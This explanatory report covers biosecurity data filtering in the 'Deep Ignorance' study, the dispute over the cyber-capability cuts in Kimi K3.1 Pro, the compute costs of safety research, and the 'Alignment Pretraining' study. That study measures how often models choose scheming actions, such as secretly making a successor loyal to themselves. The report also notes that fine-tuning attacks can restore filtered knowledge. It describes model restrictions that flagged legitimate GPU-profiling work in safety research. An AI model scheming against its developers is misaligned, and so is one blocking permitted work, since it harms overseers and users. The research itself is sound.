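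*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that filtering the training data of biological models slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it when the data are public. It adds that general-purpose language models can now help people remove such safeguards. An attacker may therefore need less skill than O'Brien and colleagues assumed in 2025.

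### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that he was "somewhat worried" that the paper had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". He thought it had concentrated on what filtering could do, and should have stressed that filtering prevents learning but is insufficient for open-weight models, because attackers can fine-tune them on relevant data or put the data in the prompt. He cited the study's own results and the survey by Casper and colleagues as support.

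A footnote in the paper argued that a model with a search tool would help an attacker little, because the attacker could use the same tool directly. O'Brien has since changed his mind. He thinks he was relying too much on the chatbots of summer 2025, which mostly gave people information, whereas agents also do the work. He knows how to program, yet he says he gets "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, someone who already has the relevant papers might still gain a great deal from an agent that can read them and carry out tasks.

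None of this changes the measurements, and the original abstract did say that filtered models could use information in the prompt. But it makes the open-book result more important than it seemed in 2025, when the paper treated that weakness mainly as a reason to add a second safeguard. O'Brien now says that a robust solution would have to stop a model from learning the dangerous subject or reasoning about it in context, and that nobody knows how to do this yet. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. He wants developers of open-weight models to invest heavily in better methods, and worries that companies are treating filtering as if it were already enough.

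One reader had seen little about filtering from open-weight developers and asked O'Brien which companies he meant. Another argued that companies advertising filtered models usually release weak ones to earn a reputation for openness, so the safeguard hardly matters. O'Brien disagreed and pointed to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had just announced.

### The dispute over Kimi K3.1 Pro

Besides filtering the training text, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the tasks used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts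 therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, which supports O'Brien's low opinion of the results.

Moonshot's stated goal was modest. It did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). By Moonshot's own count, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so the cuts brought K3.1 Pro below a model that people could already use. O'Brien complained partly about the publicity, because the headlines reported that Moonshot had curbed the model's hacking ability but left out how small the reduction was.

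Kimi K3.1 Pro is also a poor test of the idea behind *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the model shares its base with K3 and differs mainly in later training. If so, the new cuts came too late to affect what it learned in its original pretraining. Hacking is also harder to separate from the abilities a developer wants to keep. Moonshot tried to preserve general coding skill, and a model that understands software well can use much of that knowledge to find flaws in it. The reported scores predate any attempt outside the company to train the missing skills back in.

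The reader who had dismissed filtered models as weak accepted that the model Moonshot was demonstrating mattered, but expected the company to eventually publish the weights of a lesser one. In November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) described the published model as the company's flagship. According to Raschka, it led the open-weight models on a general index by early December, so the prediction appears to have been wrong.

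## What it took to run the study

Training the models was by far the largest computing expense. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 contract, on a cluster of 128 H100s, Nvidia processors built for AI work. Each complete model took about five days to train. The filtering and the attacks needed far less computing, and the team did much of that work on donated and public machines.

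### One model

Engineers measure the computation in a training run in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. The usual estimate is 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To predict a token (the forward pass), the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which gives 2PD for all D tokens. Learning from the error (the backward pass) takes about 4PD, because the program has to calculate both how to adjust each layer's weights and how much of the error to pass back to the layer before. O'Brien and colleagues mistakenly give 2PD for the backward pass, which would make the total 4PD instead of the 6PD they start from. The mistake doesn't affect their budget, which uses a measured figure of 8.32PD.

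Most of the excess over 6PD comes from activation checkpointing. To save memory, the program stores only some of the activations from the forward pass and recalculates the rest for the backward pass. This amounts to nearly a second forward pass and adds at most 2PD. The remaining 0.32PD probably comes largely from attention, the step in which a model compares the tokens in a passage with each other, because the usual formula leaves it out.

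For a model with 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, the calculation is:

8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (550 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs

Each H100 averaged 558 × 10¹² FLOPs per second, or 56% of Nvidia's stated maximum. Dividing the total FLOPs by that rate gives 15,632 GPU-hours, or about five days on 128 processors. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a later study with models of the same size, assumed a price of $1.75 per GPU-hour. At that price, one run would cost about $27,000.

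For comparison, the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster*, a free service for outside safety researchers, has 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Based on the two chips' rated speeds, training one *Deep Ignorance* model would take the whole cluster nearly four weeks.

### The whole project

O'Brien and colleagues don't say how many runs the contract paid for, but the released models imply four pretraining runs, one on unfiltered data and three on data from different filters. They also imply about eight annealing runs, including two that mixed in false biology. This rough estimate leaves out circuit breaking because it is only a short extra stage.

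| Stage | Estimated runs | Tokens per run | Estimated GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4 | 500 billion | 56,800 |
| Annealing | 8 | 50 billion | 11,400 |
| Total | 12 | – | 68,200 |

These runs would have taken the cluster about 22 days and, at $1.75 per GPU-hour, cost about $119,000. The contract was for $476,000, four times as much. The paper gives no breakdown, but the team may have paid a higher hourly price, made trial runs that it didn't release, or paid for processors that sat idle between runs. A group that repeated only the successful runs would probably spend well under $476,000 on computing, but it would also have to pay staff salaries, which that figure excludes.

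### Filtering and attacks

Building the filter and applying the classifier at both stages of training took only 0.83% as many FLOPs as one training run, and the Weak Filter took 0.61%. Using a Llama model to rewrite biology papers as training data for the classifier accounted for about half of the 0.83%.

Filtering took a larger share of machine time than of FLOPs. The full run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which is 18% of the time needed to train one model. The share of time is larger because the GPUs did only about 1% as much arithmetic per second during filtering as during training. Part of the work was also a keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors and isn't included in the FLOP count. Anyone who rents a cluster pays by the hour, so 18% is the better guide to the cost of this run.

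One filtering pass can supply data for several models, however, and 2,880 GPU-hours is about 4% of the estimated training time for the whole project. The compute needed for filtering also depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it would be a smaller fraction of the training compute for a developer training a much larger model on the same text.

The attacks took much less compute than training. One fine-tuning attack took 17 hours on two H200s, a newer Nvidia processor, for a total of 34 GPU-hours. The paper lists eleven models as tested in its main experiments. Four such attacks on each would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of one training run. An outside group could therefore attack the released models on a small budget, without training its own.

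### How the team kept the cost down

Reusing pretraining runs saved the most compute. Annealing starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights, so researchers can anneal the same pretrained model several times on different data. Four of the annealing runs started from the model pretrained with the keyword filter. Training all eight annealed models from scratch would have taken about 125,000 GPU-hours instead of 68,000.

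O'Brien and colleagues also stopped training early. They wanted the baseline to reach 50% on the raw WMDP-Bio test, so that filtering would have some knowledge to remove, and they spent the rest of their budget on more filtering experiments. To help the baseline get there, they put more scientific text than usual into the annealing data, about 30% of which was academic papers and encyclopedia articles. Stopping early made the baseline weak, which left only a narrow range in which to measure the effect of filtering.

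Leaving out chat training saved the researchers work and kept another source of variation out of the comparison, but it saved little computing. When Tice and colleagues later gave similar models instruction training, the main stage used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used in pretraining.

Much of the rest was already available. The web text came from DCLM, and the AI company Zyphra had already removed the duplicates. EleutherAI had its own training software, GPT-NeoX, and its own model design from Pythia. Paid experts had already written the WMDP test, and WMDP's labelled papers supplied the keywords, the classifier's best training examples and the material for the attacks. A group without these would have had to collect hundreds of millions of documents, write software to train one model across 128 processors, and hire biologists.

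### Borrowed machines and a small core team

CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the processors that EleutherAI used to develop the filters. Prime Intellect, which rents out computing power, dealt with hardware faults on the pretraining cluster. The attacks ran on Isambard, a British public research cluster, and the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship partly funded O'Brien.

O'Brien and Casper led the experiments and wrote much of the paper, and O'Brien worked out how to correct the knowledge test. Five of the other eight authors gave technical, logistical and writing support, and three senior researchers advised. According to the acknowledgements, one person coordinated between EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, and another arranged computing for the attacks.

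### The released models

EleutherAI published the baseline model and 17 others with filtering, a post-training safeguard or both. It also released 101 checkpoints from each pretraining run and 11 from each annealing run. Researchers can use these models and checkpoints to see when a model acquires a piece of knowledge, or to compare the internals of a model that has it with those of one that doesn't, without paying for pretraining themselves.

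The team also published its code and the unfiltered training data, but not the filtered version. Anyone with both versions could compare them and extract the removed documents, which would be ready-made data for a fine-tuning attack. Withholding the filtered version offers limited protection, because the original web text is public and someone could build a similar filter.

The models are meant for research and make poor assistants, since they often repeat themselves and don't follow instructions. The page for the baseline, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, lists 225 downloads in one month. The baseline's most substantial known use is in *Alignment Pretraining*, which O'Brien also worked on.

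### Alignment Pretraining

Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model behaves worse because it was trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. Training data contain science fiction about murderous computers, and news stories and technical papers about deceptive AI. A model told that it is an AI assistant might imitate the AI systems described in these texts.

They compared four main models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They made the unfiltered one by giving the pretrained *Deep Ignorance* baseline a new midtraining stage. They trained another on data from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of pretraining documents. The other two kept the unfiltered data and added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

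The test had 4,174 questions with two options each, a good action and a tempting bad one. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. On questions that had matching artificial documents, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering reduced this to 31%, and adding the good examples reduced it to 9%. Adding the bad examples raised it to 51%. On 1,503 further questions with no matching documents, the good examples still reduced the rate of bad choices from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples made no difference.

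Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same instruction training. They also tried adding the good examples only late in training, and later changed their research plans because of the results. The table shows how often the models made bad choices after instruction training, on the questions with matching documents. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

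| When the model saw the good examples | Tokens of examples | Bad choices | With the added prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 13% | 9% |
| In midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 24% | 14% |
| In a short stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 15% | 9% |

The short final stage worked almost as well as adding examples throughout, and used less than a tenth of the text. Midtraining alone produced about half the full improvement without the added prompt, and about four-fifths with it.

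There are reasons for caution about the size of the effect. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the results vary by chance. They also tested OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2 trained without this treatment, and it made bad choices 8% of the time with the added prompt, about as rarely as their best models. The comparison within the study is still good evidence that the documents mattered, but other ways of training can reach a similar score. The good examples also lowered average performance on seven general tests by two to four percentage points, and did not stop later fine-tuning on harmful advice from making the models broadly misaligned.

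Training used nearly the same setup as *Deep Ignorance*, with 256 GH200s, which combine an Nvidia GPU with an ordinary processor. Tice and colleagues estimate that each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000. This is more than 15,632 hours mostly because training ran more slowly, at 449 × 10¹² FLOPs per second. By the same arithmetic, reusing the *Deep Ignorance* checkpoint saved about $30,000. Tice and colleagues write that open resources from EleutherAI, Zyphra, Ai2 and Hugging Face had "dramatically reduced" the barrier to this kind of research, and that they did not need to write the training software or gather the web text themselves.

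### Paying for a pretraining group

*Alignment Pretraining* was the first paper from Geodesic Research, a non-profit in Cambridge founded in July 2025. O'Brien joined the group through the same fellowship that had supported him during *Deep Ignorance*.

In an early request for seed money, Geodesic Research wrote, "Staffing, not compute, is our bottleneck," and asked for $450,000 to cover six months. About $330,000 was for three researchers and $120,000 for someone to handle recruitment, contracts and other operations. The UK AI Security Institute had already provided about $500,000 worth of H100 time for the first quarter of 2026, enough to train about fourteen models at the price in *Alignment Pretraining*.

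Later in 2026, the group announced a computing partnership with the institute and a larger grant, not yet final, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It also has access to Isambard's roughly 5,000 GH200 chips and plans to acquire another cluster. The British government paid for much of this capacity. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, was one of two supercomputers in the £250 million first stage of a national programme, which the government has promised to make twenty times larger by 2030 (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*).

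In October 2026, Nvidia also pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British AI safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). That averages $50 million a year, about a hundred times the value of the *Deep Ignorance* contract. But the pledge is for machine time rather than grants, so it won't pay salaries, which Geodesic named as its main constraint.

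### The move to midtraining

Despite this extra computing, Geodesic is moving away from full pretraining. It now takes large open-weight models that other developers have pretrained and changes their midtraining and early post-training. It gives three reasons:

- *Alignment Pretraining* suggested that midtraining was enough for the behaviour the group wants to influence.
- Starting from an existing model makes it possible to study much more capable systems. O'Brien has said that the earlier models were simple because the team was training from scratch on a limited budget.
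- Researchers at leading AI companies advised that a change to midtraining is easier for them to adopt than one that requires training a new model from the beginning.

The group mostly uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token. Geodesic considers it roughly as capable as OpenAI's o4-mini. By the formula above, training it on 50 billion tokens would take about a sixth of the FLOPs of one complete *Deep Ignorance* run. In practice the saving would be smaller, because engineers have to split a model this large across many processors, which spend time exchanging data.

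This approach suits research on behaviour, where the aim is to add something late in training and see whether it lasts. It could not have replaced pretraining in *Deep Ignorance*, because Nemotron has already learned whatever biology was in Nvidia's data.

Geodesic wants AI companies to use its results, and its advisers include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It stays outside the companies so it can publish its methods and models in full, but it calls working without their internal information "a genuine challenge".

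O'Brien, who also wrote the post *Reducing the Resource Gap Between Lab and External Safety Researchers*, describes some practical difficulties. During negotiations over computing, he wondered whether a contract with a European data centre would be riskier than an American one, and whether outside groups should pay for formal security certification so that companies might one day trust them with private models.

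O'Brien has also run into restrictions on Claude Fable, the Anthropic model he uses to help run experiments. They flagged ambitious infrastructure work, especially the analysis of detailed GPU performance records, but did not stop the model from launching and monitoring training runs. Engineers use those records to find out why GPUs are running slower than they could, so losing this help could make training more expensive. O'Brien could use Opus, another Claude model, instead, but did not yet know how much difference that would make. He called it the first case in which such restrictions "might materially affect" his safety research.
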